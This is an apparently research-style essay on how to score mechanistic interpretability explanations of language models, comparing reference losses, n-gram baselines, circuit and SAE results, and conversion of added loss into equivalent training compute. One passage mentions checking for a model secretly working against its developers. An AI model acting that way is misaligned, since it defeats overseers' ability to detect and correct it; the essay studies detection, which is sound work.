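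Such an experiment would need many runs, because circuits vary widely even when the ablation stays the same. Drori's searches differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, yet some found the right rule and others the wrong one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits extracted from Pythia-1.4B for words of similar frequency shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, although they performed equally well.

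The method of comparing circuits adds more variation. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, measured how much the circuits of a dense and a weight-sparse model overlap on simple logical proofs. The two circuits appeared to share most of their heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A difference between two ablations would therefore mean little unless it were larger than the differences between repeated runs with the same ablation.

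## The case for comparing with trivial predictors and smaller models

Every reference loss so far has come from damaging the model. We can instead compare an explanation with a working predictor that is much simpler than the model, such as a table of word pairs or a small language model.

The argument for these comparisons comes from *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who were sceptical of the field's progress, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The sceptics pointed out that on a scale that starts from mean ablation, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 that covered only what GPT-2 small can also do would therefore score well, even though it left out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable. Nanda agreed that basic syntax accounts for much of the loss, and that mean ablation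 may destroy even that.

### Predictors that need no network

The simplest predictor ignores the text and gives the same probabilities at every position. If such a constant predictor gives token t the probability q(t), and t makes up a share p(t) of the text, its average loss is

−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t) + KL(p‖q).

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best constant predictor therefore assigns each token a probability equal to its frequency in the text. This is the unigram model, and its loss is the entropy of the token frequencies.

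A bigram model keeps a separate list of next-token frequencies for each current token, so it can learn that "York" often follows "New". An n-gram model bases its prediction on the previous n − 1 tokens. Longer n-grams predict better, but many sequences of five words never occur in the data, so the model needs a rule for scoring unseen sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses Stupid Backoff, which falls back on shorter sequences when a longer one is missing. The resulting scores need not add up to 1, so they don't give a proper loss, but they are good enough for checking how closely a network's predictions follow n-grams.

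### Scoring simple models as explanations

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They report entropies of 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so it can be used to compare models that split text into different tokens. HyperAI's *Language Modelling On The Pile* lists losses in the same unit for several GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

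The table treats each simpler predictor as an "explanation" of GPT-3 Babbage, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a loss of 0.872 bits per byte. It uses a uniform guess over Pythia's 50,277 tokens in place of zero ablation. The uniform guess has a loss of about 3.90 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes. In Pythia-70M, zero ablation gave some losses above that of a uniform guess and some below it.

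| Predictor | Bits per byte | Nats per four bytes | Score against uniform guess | Score against unigram | Score against bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 2.89 | 8.0 | 33% | 0% | −73% |
| Bigram | 2.04 | 5.7 | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1.225 | 3.4 | 88% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.047 | 2.9 | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.963 | 2.7 | 97% | 95% | 92% |

These comparisons are approximate because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on different text, which puts it at a disadvantage, and because the n-gram models were scored on the same text used to count the n-grams, which makes them look slightly better than they are. Even so, a table of word pairs gets 61% of the way from a uniform guess to Babbage, and GPT-2 small gets 88% of the way.

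Zero ablation can give much higher scores than this. If the reference loss were 2.4 times that of a uniform guess, as it is at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the bigram table would score 87% as an explanation of Babbage, and even the list of token frequencies would score 77%.

Networks learn these simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues generated text from unigram and bigram tables and tested Pythia models on it throughout training. The loss on this text reached a low between about steps 64 and 256, then rose as the models learned patterns that the tables lack. It later fell again in larger models, which could infer the tables' statistics from the preceding text.

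The early drop in loss brings little grammatical ability. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports Pythia-160M's loss during training and its accuracy on BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Between steps 2 and 128, the loss fell from 11.04 to 8.19 nats, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the loss fell by only 0.73 nats, while accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. An explanation that recovered only the first 3 nats would have recovered little or none of the grammar that BLiMP measures.

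Larger models' predictions also correlate less with n-gram statistics. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), the correlation with 5-gram statistics was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

### One reference for the whole model

A trivial predictor's loss depends only on the text and how it is split into tokens, so the reference loss is the same at every site in a model. Scores from different layers therefore rank explanations by how much loss they add. Scores based on zero ablation can fail to do this.

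The drawback is that any explanation of a small component scores well. Deleting the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B adds only 0.030 nats to the loss. If the reference loss is 2 nats above the original, the claim that this attention block does nothing would score 98.5%. A bigram reference is therefore better suited to explanations of a whole model, or of everything passing through one layer, than to explanations of a single block.

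For circuits, *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) suggests running the bigram predictor inside the model. Chang and Bergen searched the parameters of trained models, excluding embeddings and normalisation layers, for a subset that makes bigram predictions when the rest are set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters had per-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a bigram model. Removing these subnetworks badly damaged the full models.

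Chang and Bergen propose starting from this subnetwork instead of an empty circuit. A researcher would add a claimed circuit to it and check whether the behaviour appears. An empty circuit can't make even basic predictions, so a claimed circuit that relies on them may fail when tested alone. But the search also found subnetworks with fairly high correlations in networks with random weights, especially when Chang and Bergen supplied trained embeddings. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that the trained model makes its predictions this way.

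### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's own work on causal scrubbing includes an explanation that scored well but predicted worse than a constant guess. The explanation was for a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings of up to 40 parentheses, it is right 99.99% of the time and has a loss of 0.0003.

A string balances if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The experimenters hypothesized that two heads check the first condition and a third checks the second. They then added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The final version of the hypothesis also described how the heads get the information they need.

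They used shuffled labels as the reference, which gave a loss of 4.30. But only 26% of the strings balance, so a predictor that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

The last column of the table uses this constant guess as the reference.

| Predictor | Loss | Accuracy | Score against shuffled labels | Score against constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
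| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two tests in three heads | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| With the check on the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Final, most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |

The final hypothesis combined an account of the counting heads, which scored 88% alone, with an account of the third head, which scored 84%. Combining the accounts roughly summed their added losses, and the resulting loss was more than twice that of the constant guess. On the experimenters' scale, the final hypothesis scored 72%, and the constant guess would have scored 87%.

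The experimenters acknowledged this in a later comment and said they should have included the constant guess in the original table. The comment gives the final score as 80% in one sentence and 72% in another. The published losses imply that 72% is correct.

They still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model stays very confident even when the explanation is slightly wrong, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. They expected that adjusting the model's confidence with a simple fitted formula would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

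The accuracy figures support this defence. The scrubbed model is right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. Suppose someone used only its yes-or-no answers and gave each a probability of 82%. The loss would be

−(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18) = 0.471.

This beats the constant guess, so the explanation does contain information about the input. Its score against the constant guess would rise from −113% to 18%, which is still far below 72%. It might rise further if the adjustment also used how confident the model was in each answer. Another commenter didn't object to testing models in a way that makes them worse than a constant guess, but thought such results need extensive justification before anyone else should care about them.

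### The last few per cent

If simple predictors account for most of the loss, a strong model's capabilities must lie in the remainder. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of the loss on web text, relative to a unigram or bigram model, would reduce the model to the level of GPT-3.5. Greenblatt called this a ballpark figure that needed checking.

The same effect appears in the smaller models above. An explanation that scored 92% against a bigram reference would leave Babbage predicting no better than Ada, which has about a quarter as many parameters. The 98% figure also depends on the reference, since for Babbage, 98% against a unigram model is equivalent to 96.5% against a bigram model.

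Greenblatt worried that an explanation scoring 90% might cover only abilities that were never dangerous. It might also cover some of GPT-4's new abilities, but you couldn't tell from the score. Anyone who wanted to rule out the possibility that a model was secretly working against its developers would have to examine the missing 10% as well.

Nanda found the point compelling but doubted that safety depends on such a high average. Nanda thought much of the important difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Suppose two models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token. The better model could give every correct token a 5% higher probability, or it could gain 5 nats on one token in a hundred, enough to raise a probability from 0.6% to 90%. The average gap is the same in both cases, but the second improvement would matter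 far more to someone relying on those tokens.

As evidence, Nanda cited *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. As Nanda said, larger models had a loss near zero on more tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at a particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes, which suggests that many abilities each contributed a little. These results only partly fit Nanda's description, and they provide little evidence about GPT-4 because the largest model tested had 6.4 billion parameters.

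They also disagreed about what causes the missing percentage. Nanda thought that some of it could come from clumsy ablations, which can disturb the scale of activations or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation might avoid such problems. The sceptics saw no reason to rule out that the explanation itself was importantly wrong. Li and Janson later ablated single components, and their results give Nanda some support. But they didn't test explanations, so their results don't show how much of an explanation's missing score is harmless.

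### The copy-suppression head

Nanda's best example of a useful partial explanation was an attention head in GPT-2 small that *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had studied on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war".

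To test this account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output that didn't fit it:

1. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. They replaced the output from all other tokens with its mean.
2. From the output they had kept, they retained only the part that directly lowers the probability of the token being read.
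3. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's, and divided it by the divergence when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its mean. One minus this ratio is the score.

The head scored 76.9% on the full test, 81.1% with the second step alone and 95.2% with the first alone. On the 1% of tokens where mean ablation did the most damage, the full test gave 88.1%, so the explanation worked better on tokens where the head mattered more.

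The test largely takes the head's attention as given and doesn't explain precisely when or how strongly the head suppresses a token. A stricter version also limited the information that determines where the head attends, keeping only the directions that are relevant under the explanation. According to Nanda, this reduced the score to between 30% and 40%.

Nanda also noted that McDougall and colleagues had sampled from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, and that 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. As far as Nanda knew, they had found no case where the head mattered for another reason. The sceptics replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation, and that the standard might need to be "many nines of reliability" rather than better than 50%.

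The two sides were asking for different things. The examples and the 76.9% are good evidence of the head's main job, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing else important, which someone checking for hidden behaviour would need to know.

### Why a better reference doesn't set the standard

Nanda suggested measuring what share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation accounts for. One sceptic replied that this is "just a rescaling" of the score against unigram statistics, so it would not settle how high the score must be.

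The conversion rule for scores shows why. Suppose an explanation of Babbage adds 0.04 bits per byte to its loss.

| Reference | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 98.7% |
| Unigram | 98.0% |
| Bigram | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 88.7% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 56% |

A stronger reference makes the explanation's shortcomings easier to see. It also makes a score of zero easier to interpret, since anyone can try Ada and see what a model at that level can do. But a reader can't tell from either score, 98% or 56%, whether an added loss of 0.04 bits per byte is acceptable.

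Greenblatt also offered a more concrete target, saying it would be very impressive if researchers could explain any component of GPT-2 medium so well that explaining all its components equally well would leave a model as good as GPT-2 small. On HyperAI's figures, the combined explanation would have to score about 93% against a unigram reference or 86% against a bigram one. That is below the 98% estimated for GPT-4, mainly because the two GPT-2 models are further apart in loss.

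### Tasks that small models fail

As a different remedy, the sceptics proposed choosing a task that small models can't do, such as hard multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and looking for a circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage when everything else is resampled. Word-pair statistics help little with such a task, so the score would reflect abilities that small models lack.

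Greenblatt gave approximate figures for APPS, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 solved about 50% of the interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 about 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would recover two thirds of the difference:

(40 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 67%.

Unlike 67% of the loss on web text, this would show that the explanation includes something that GPT-3.5 doesn't have.

A model's performance on these tasks is hard to explain because they draw on many parts of the model at once. Greenblatt expected reaching 40% on APPS to be hard for much the same reason as recovering 98% of the loss on web text. In a later comment on the dialogue, one participant said that preserving 80% of a model's accuracy on such tasks is probably much harder than recovering 80% of its loss. Nanda thought that factual questions would depend on knowledge spread over many MLPs, and suggested studying pairs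 of specific prompts instead.

Even a circuit that passed would only show which parts of the model matter. The participants agreed that an explanation must also include what those parts do. One way to test this more directly, suggested in the dialogue, is to add an explanation derived from a large model to a small model and see whether the small model then gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance.

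### Weaker versions of the same model

A smaller model has its own weights and perhaps its own training data, so it differs from the model under study in more than ability. In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob proposes comparing a model with weaker versions of itself. He mainly argues that researchers always interpret a network at some level of precision and should state which.

To illustrate the problem, Vaintrob writes that n-grams of up to three or four tokens account for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model, but gives no figures. The bigram score of 61% for Babbage suggests that the longer n-grams would have to contribute a great deal. Vaintrob agrees, however, that an n-gram model predicts worse than even a very small transformer, so it should not count as an explanation of Llama. Vaintrob adds in a footnote that a few papers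 claim excellent results while explaining less of the loss than a bigram model would.

The proposed comparison works as follows:

1. Create a series of weaker versions of the model, from untrained to fully trained, and measure the loss of each.
2. Choose a level of loss, such as the loss with the explanation inserted, and find the version that matches it.
3. Repeat the interpretability experiment on that version and compare the results.

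The third step lets a researcher compare two predictors token by token, which a new reference loss doesn't allow. Two predictors with the same average loss may make different mistakes. If the model with the explanation inserted predicted Nanda's crucial tokens better than the matching weaker version, it would have kept something that its average loss doesn't show.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can serve as weaker versions of it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Pythia-160M has a loss of 4.71 nats at step 2,000. If an explanation of the finished model gave the same loss on the same text, this would be the checkpoint to compare it with. Pythia-70M reaches almost the same loss, 4.73, at step 4,000, and both score 72% on the grammar test. A model with an explanation inserted might score differently at that loss, because the insertion could destroy one ability and leave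 another intact.

Vaintrob objects to checkpoints for a different reason. Networks often learn narrow, memorised patterns before more general ones, but a useful weaker version of a network would keep the general patterns and lose the memorised ones. Vaintrob therefore prefers Langevin sampling, which starts from the trained weights and alternates small training steps with random noise to find nearby weights with a chosen, higher loss. In theory, the noise removes mechanisms that need a lot of information but improve the loss only a little, so memorised examples should go first. This takes more compute than fine-tuning the model but less than retraining it.

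Vaintrob suggests letting the loss rise by the gap between the model and a much better one. Behaviour that survives this increase would count as general. This would be a lenient standard for a complete explanation. If Babbage were the better model, an explanation of GPT-2 small would be allowed to add 0.35 bits per byte to the loss, a score of only 57% against a bigram reference. Greenblatt's standard is stricter because the explanation must preserve a model's improvement over its weaker predecessor.

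Vaintrob also warns that loss may be the wrong measure of precision. Fine-tuning changes loss unpredictably, and some models can lower it just by adjusting their confidence, as the parenthesis checker could after scrubbing. Matching models by loss could therefore pair a capable but overconfident model with a weak one.

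## The case for stating lost loss as training compute

An explanation's loss is easier to interpret when compared with that of a smaller model or an early checkpoint that predicts about as well as the network does with the explanation inserted. In 2024 OpenAI also reported how much training such a weaker model would need. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. With the SAE's reconstructions in place of the true activations, GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a scale where replacing those activations with zeros scores 0%. But it predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

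OpenAI's researchers prefer the second figure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure pretraining compute recovered.

### From nats to compute

The conversion relies on a regularity in how language models improve. If C is the training compute, the loss follows approximately

L(C) = E + kC^(−b).

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text and remains however much compute the developer uses. The rest, kC^(−b), is the reducible loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve of this form. The company fitted it to much smaller models trained in the same way, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code with high accuracy.

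Let R be the original model's reducible loss and D the loss that the explanation adds.

1. The original model used compute C₀, so R = kC₀^(−b).
2. A model that matches the network with the explanation inserted would use compute C₁, so R + D = kC₁^(−b).
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives R/(R + D) = (C₁/C₀)^b.
4. The share of compute recovered is therefore

C₁/C₀ = (R / (R + D))^(1/b).

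This formula depends only on the exponent b and the size of the added loss relative to the reducible loss, so it doesn't involve an ablation.

A value for b comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind's predecessor trained over 400 models. They fitted the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens T:

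L(N, T) = E + A/N^α + B/T^β.

Training takes about 6NT operations. With that product fixed, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less text, which lowers the parameter term by α per cent and raises the token term by β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/T^β. The two terms then stay in the same ratio as compute grows and shrink at the same rate, which works out as

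b = αβ/(α + β).

The fitted exponents were 0.339 and 0.285, so b is about 0.155. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot, refitted them and got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which make b about 0.178. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

The table uses b = 0.155.

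| Added loss (nats) | Reducible loss 1.0 | Reducible loss 0.5 | Reducible loss 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 88% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 54% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% | 0.03% |

An added loss of 0.1 nats leaves 54% of the compute in the first column and 7% in the last. With the later fit, the two figures are 59% and 10%. Raising the reducible loss by about 11% halves the equivalent compute, and raising it by 43% cuts it by nine tenths.

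OpenAI's SAE must therefore have raised GPT-4's loss by something like 43% of its reducible loss, or 51% with the later value of b. This is compatible with the score of 98.2%. For example, if zeroing the residual stream raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, that score would mean the SAE added 0.18 nats, and GPT-4's reducible loss would be about 0.4 nats.

### Why the same added loss costs more in a stronger model

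Training removes reducible loss, so a strong model has little of it left. These examples use an irreducible loss of 1.82, the value Besiroglu and colleagues found. An explanation that raises a weak model's loss by half a nat, from 4.5 to 5.0, is equivalent to cutting its training compute to 38%. The same increase in a strong model's loss, from 2.0 to 2.5, is equivalent to cutting its compute to 0.06%. On a scale that starts from a uniform guess, however, the strong model would score slightly higher.

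This matters when an explanation captures a network's most common mechanisms and misses the rest. Suppose a network learns its mechanisms in order of usefulness, and its reducible loss after learning n of them is proportional to n^(−0.3). An explanation that captured only the most useful tenth of the mechanisms would double the reducible loss. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, of which 0.2 are reducible, the loss would rise to 2.2. With a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens as the baseline, the explanation would score 98% despite missing nine out of ten mechanisms.

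The same explanation would score about 1% if its loss were converted to compute, even though it explains 10% of the mechanisms. The compute score is the share of pretraining compute recovered, and it equals the share of mechanisms explained only under particular assumptions about how many mechanisms the model learns per unit of compute.

### A whole language model converted

The most detailed results come from the decomposition of a four-layer language model into simple weight parts. For each way of switching parts off, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss and recorded how far through training the model had been when it had the same loss. All rows after the first leave out the small remainder that the parts don't cover. The last column adds the score against a uniform guess over the 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.83.

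| Parts left running | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered against uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% |
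| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The score against a uniform guess is above 96% in every row, while the compute recovered falls from 82% to 8%. The original network trained for 100,000 steps, so the network in the last row predicts no better than the original did after 8,000 steps.

The 82.4% measures how well the parts add up to the original weights. It doesn't score a simplified account of the model, because every part is still running. The losses are rounded to two decimals, so the true difference in that row could be anywhere between almost zero and 0.02 nats. The training curve is so flat near its end that differences this small greatly change the equivalent training compute.

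The row for parts with importance above 0 is closest to how a person would use the explanation, because it keeps only the parts that matter at each token. In that row, the decomposition recovers 11.8% of the training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that they could easily have made the last four rows look almost perfect by training the decomposition on those same tests. They chose not to, because the parts could then have learned to reproduce the output without reflecting the model's computation. Tests with random masks are harder to cheat on, and tests with adversarial masks are even harder. They don't convert their adversarial results to compute, but the divergence of 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the adversarial search is far larger than any added loss in the table.

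### One layer or the whole network

The group compares its range of 8% to 27% with OpenAI's 10% and notes that it decomposed a whole model, whereas the SAE replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. This difference favors the decomposition, because errors from many sites accumulate. If the 0.23 nats in the fourth row were spread evenly over the 24 weight matrices, each matrix would add about 0.01 nats. Testing one matrix at a time would then give roughly the 82% in the second row for the same decomposition.

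If SAEs were inserted at two layers of GPT-4 and each added 43% of the reducible loss, the model would perform like one trained with less than 2% of GPT-4's compute. A circuit that runs through many layers needs SAEs at many of them. The losses from different layers may not simply add up, but nobody can work out the result for a whole model from the results for its layers.

Other differences favour the decomposition. A model with 67 million parameters has far more reducible loss left than GPT-4, so lowering its loss by one nat takes less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both developers used their compute about equally efficiently. They also measure the share of training compute differently from OpenAI, which asked how much compute it would take to train another model to the same loss.

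In a cleaner comparison, the group used one four-layer model throughout, trained transcoders for it, and replaced all four MLPs with each method's substitutes. For a given number of active parts, the group's method added less loss than the transcoders. Part of that advantage came from the training objective, because the group had trained its own parts to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to imitate activations. When the objectives matched, the group's method no longer had a clear lead, although the transcoders did worse on tests that the training hadn't targeted.

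### Three ways to find the matching model

A researcher can look for the matching weaker model among models that make the best use of their compute, earlier checkpoints from the same training run, or smaller models trained on the same number of tokens. The calculations below compare these options using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as they first fitted it. They assume that the original model has the best split between parameters and tokens.

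| Matching model | Reducible 1.0, added 0.1 | Reducible 0.2, added 0.1 | Reducible 0.2, added 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient model | 54% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Same model, earlier in training | 55% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Smaller model, same tokens | 56% | 11% | 1.4% |

The most efficient model always gives the lowest figure because, by definition, it reaches a given loss with the least compute. A large model early in its run has too many parameters for the text processed so far, and a small model trained on all the text has too few, so both use more compute than necessary. Small departures from the best split of compute between parameters and text add almost no compute, so the three methods nearly agree when the added loss is small.

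The second figure is even higher on real training curves. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each training update, on a schedule that ends with the run, and much of the final improvement comes from that reduction. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows that under the common cosine schedule, a model's loss partway through a run is higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end at that token count. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) warns against applying the usual scaling formula to intermediate steps for the same reason.

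Bushnaq and colleagues trained their model with a cosine learning-rate schedule, so a separate run that finished at a loss of 2.94 would probably have needed less compute than the 11.8% they report.

The order in the table depends on dividing by the same compute each time. This becomes a problem if the original model used its compute inefficiently, as many small models do. The four-layer model saw about 52 billion tokens, or 780 for each parameter, while Besiroglu and colleagues' fit recommends about 20. Putting the model's size and token count into that fit gives a rough idea of the consequences for an added loss of 0.13 nats:

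- On the model's own training curve, the share is 32%. The measured figure was 26.9%.
- An efficient model with the same loss would need 20% of the compute that the original actually used. By this method even a perfect explanation would score only 36%, because an efficient model could match the original itself for that much.
- Dividing instead by the compute an efficient model would need to match the original brings a perfect explanation back to 100%, and the share becomes 55%.

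The same added loss can thus count as recovering 20%, 32% or 55% of the compute, depending on the method of conversion, so a reported percentage needs to come with that method.

### How precise is the conversion?

Using the training curve takes no extra compute if the developer has kept a record of the loss, but outsiders need that record or the checkpoints. The other methods need a series of models, which take little compute to train compared with the model under study. Developers of large models often train such a series anyway, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Fitting a curve to smaller models trained on the same tokens is harder than fitting one to efficient models, because the fit has to separate the effects of parameters and data. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that separating them requires good results from a wide range of combinations, not just from the best model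 at each level of compute.

Even with a good set of models, the compute estimate may remain uncertain. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built on their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Its reducible loss is 0.23 nats under their fit and 0.16 under the later fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Adding 0.1 nats of loss would be equivalent to cutting its training compute to 10% under the first fit or 6% under the second. Raising or lowering the second fit's irreducible loss by its standard error of 0.03, with b unchanged, would change the 6% to 4% or 9%, respectively.

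In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took the curve that the standard procedure fitted to each of four published series of training runs and searched for others that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the series, these curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts the loss of larger models poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows.

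These results are less of a problem for scoring explanations because they concern predictions for models much larger than any in the data, while scoring an explanation means finding a model weaker than one that already exists. If the series includes models with losses above and below the one in question, the researcher only has to interpolate between two known points.

For small added losses, the formula for compute recovered also simplifies to about

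1 − D/(bR).

The product bR is the slope of the loss against the logarithm of compute at the original model. A few models of similar strength are enough to measure it, even if the irreducible loss isn't known exactly. The compute estimate becomes less reliable when the added loss is large or when the scaling curve was fitted to another developer's models. Scoring an SAE for Gemma with constants from Chinchilla, for example, assumes that the two developers' text, tokens and training methods were alike. An estimate made this way can distinguish 50% from 1%, but probably not 10% from 6%.

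### Small components

Converting lost loss to compute does not correct for some parts of a network mattering more than others. In Gemma-7B, deleting the attention output at layer 20 adds 0.030 nats of loss. If Gemma's reducible loss is 0.5 nats, a figure chosen only for illustration, the model without that output has the same loss as one trained with 69% of the compute. An explanation that the attention block does nothing would therefore score 69%.

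The remedy is to rescale. The gated SAE for that attention output added 0.0035 nats, which leaves 96% of the compute. Counting the deleted block as 0% and the intact model as 100% gives the SAE

(96 − 69) / (100 − 69) = 87%,

close to its 88.2% on the ordinary scale with zeros. Ablation has returned as a reference point.

A reference far worse than the model does much less harm when scores are stated in compute than on the ordinary scale, because making it even worse hardly changes the score. Zeroing the whole residual stream at the same layer raised the loss by 17 nats, which would leave Gemma with less than a billionth of its compute. A uniform guess would also leave it with practically none of that compute. The SAE for the residual stream, which added 0.25 nats, would therefore score 7% with either reference, whereas on the ordinary scale it scores 98.5% when the reference is zeroing.

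Some SAEs that look good on the ordinary scale also do badly when their lost loss is converted to training compute. Mendoza-Smith's storage-saving SAE for layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B recovered 82.8% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, but it added 2.35 nats to the model's loss. Even if the original model had a full nat of reducible loss, the model with the SAE inserted would only match one trained with about 0.04% of the compute.

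### Equal loss without equal abilities

Models with the same average loss can have different strengths, so a network with an SAE inserted may differ in this way from the weaker model it matches. A percentage of compute doesn't account for this difference, but Vaintrob's proposal to repeat experiments on the matching version of a model does.

Loss is an imperfect guide to ability even for undamaged models. OpenAI used smaller runs to predict GPT-4's success rate on most groups of problems in a programming set, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a few other tasks, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of them. On a task where larger models do worse, the model with 10% of the compute might outperform one with more.

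Neither group that has reported the measure treats it as sufficient. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. They also present text generated under each kind of mask, and most of it resembles the original model's text. OpenAI's researchers say that reconstruction is not the final aim of an SAE. They test separately whether an SAE contains features they expected, whether short descriptions predict when a feature is active, and whether removing a feature affects only a few predictions.

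These replies are fair, but they don't show which abilities the missing 90% of GPT-4's compute had produced. Running the network on ordinary benchmarks with the SAE inserted would test this directly, without needing a scaling curve.

### Results in other units

When Bushnaq and colleagues published their table in spring 2026, they knew of only one other report of the measure, OpenAI's 10%. Papers have quoted that figure more often than they have used the method. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), for example, cites the harm an SAE can do to a model, as shown by the 10% figure, as a reason to adapt the model to the SAE.

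A reader who guesses the reducible loss can roughly convert a published added loss into training compute. Results in other units, such as agreement rates, don't allow even a rough conversion. For example, the largest set of cross-layer transcoders from Ameisen and colleagues matched the original model's top token on half the test prompts. On the other half, the replacement model could have given the original's choice a probability of 30% or of 0.1%, and the agreement rate would be 50% either way. The original's choice was the right token on these prompts, so the loss on each would differ by 5.7 nats between the two cases.

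### Models built to be interpretable

Instead of explaining a finished model, researchers can train one whose structure is easier to interpret. The penalty then arises during training, and compute is again a natural unit for it. It can be stated as how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measured how this penalty changes with scale. They added a module just before the output that writes the network's final activations as a sum of contributions from over 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model learns, and a residual. They trained models with and without the module over three orders of magnitude of compute. These included ordinary models that predict the next token and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens.

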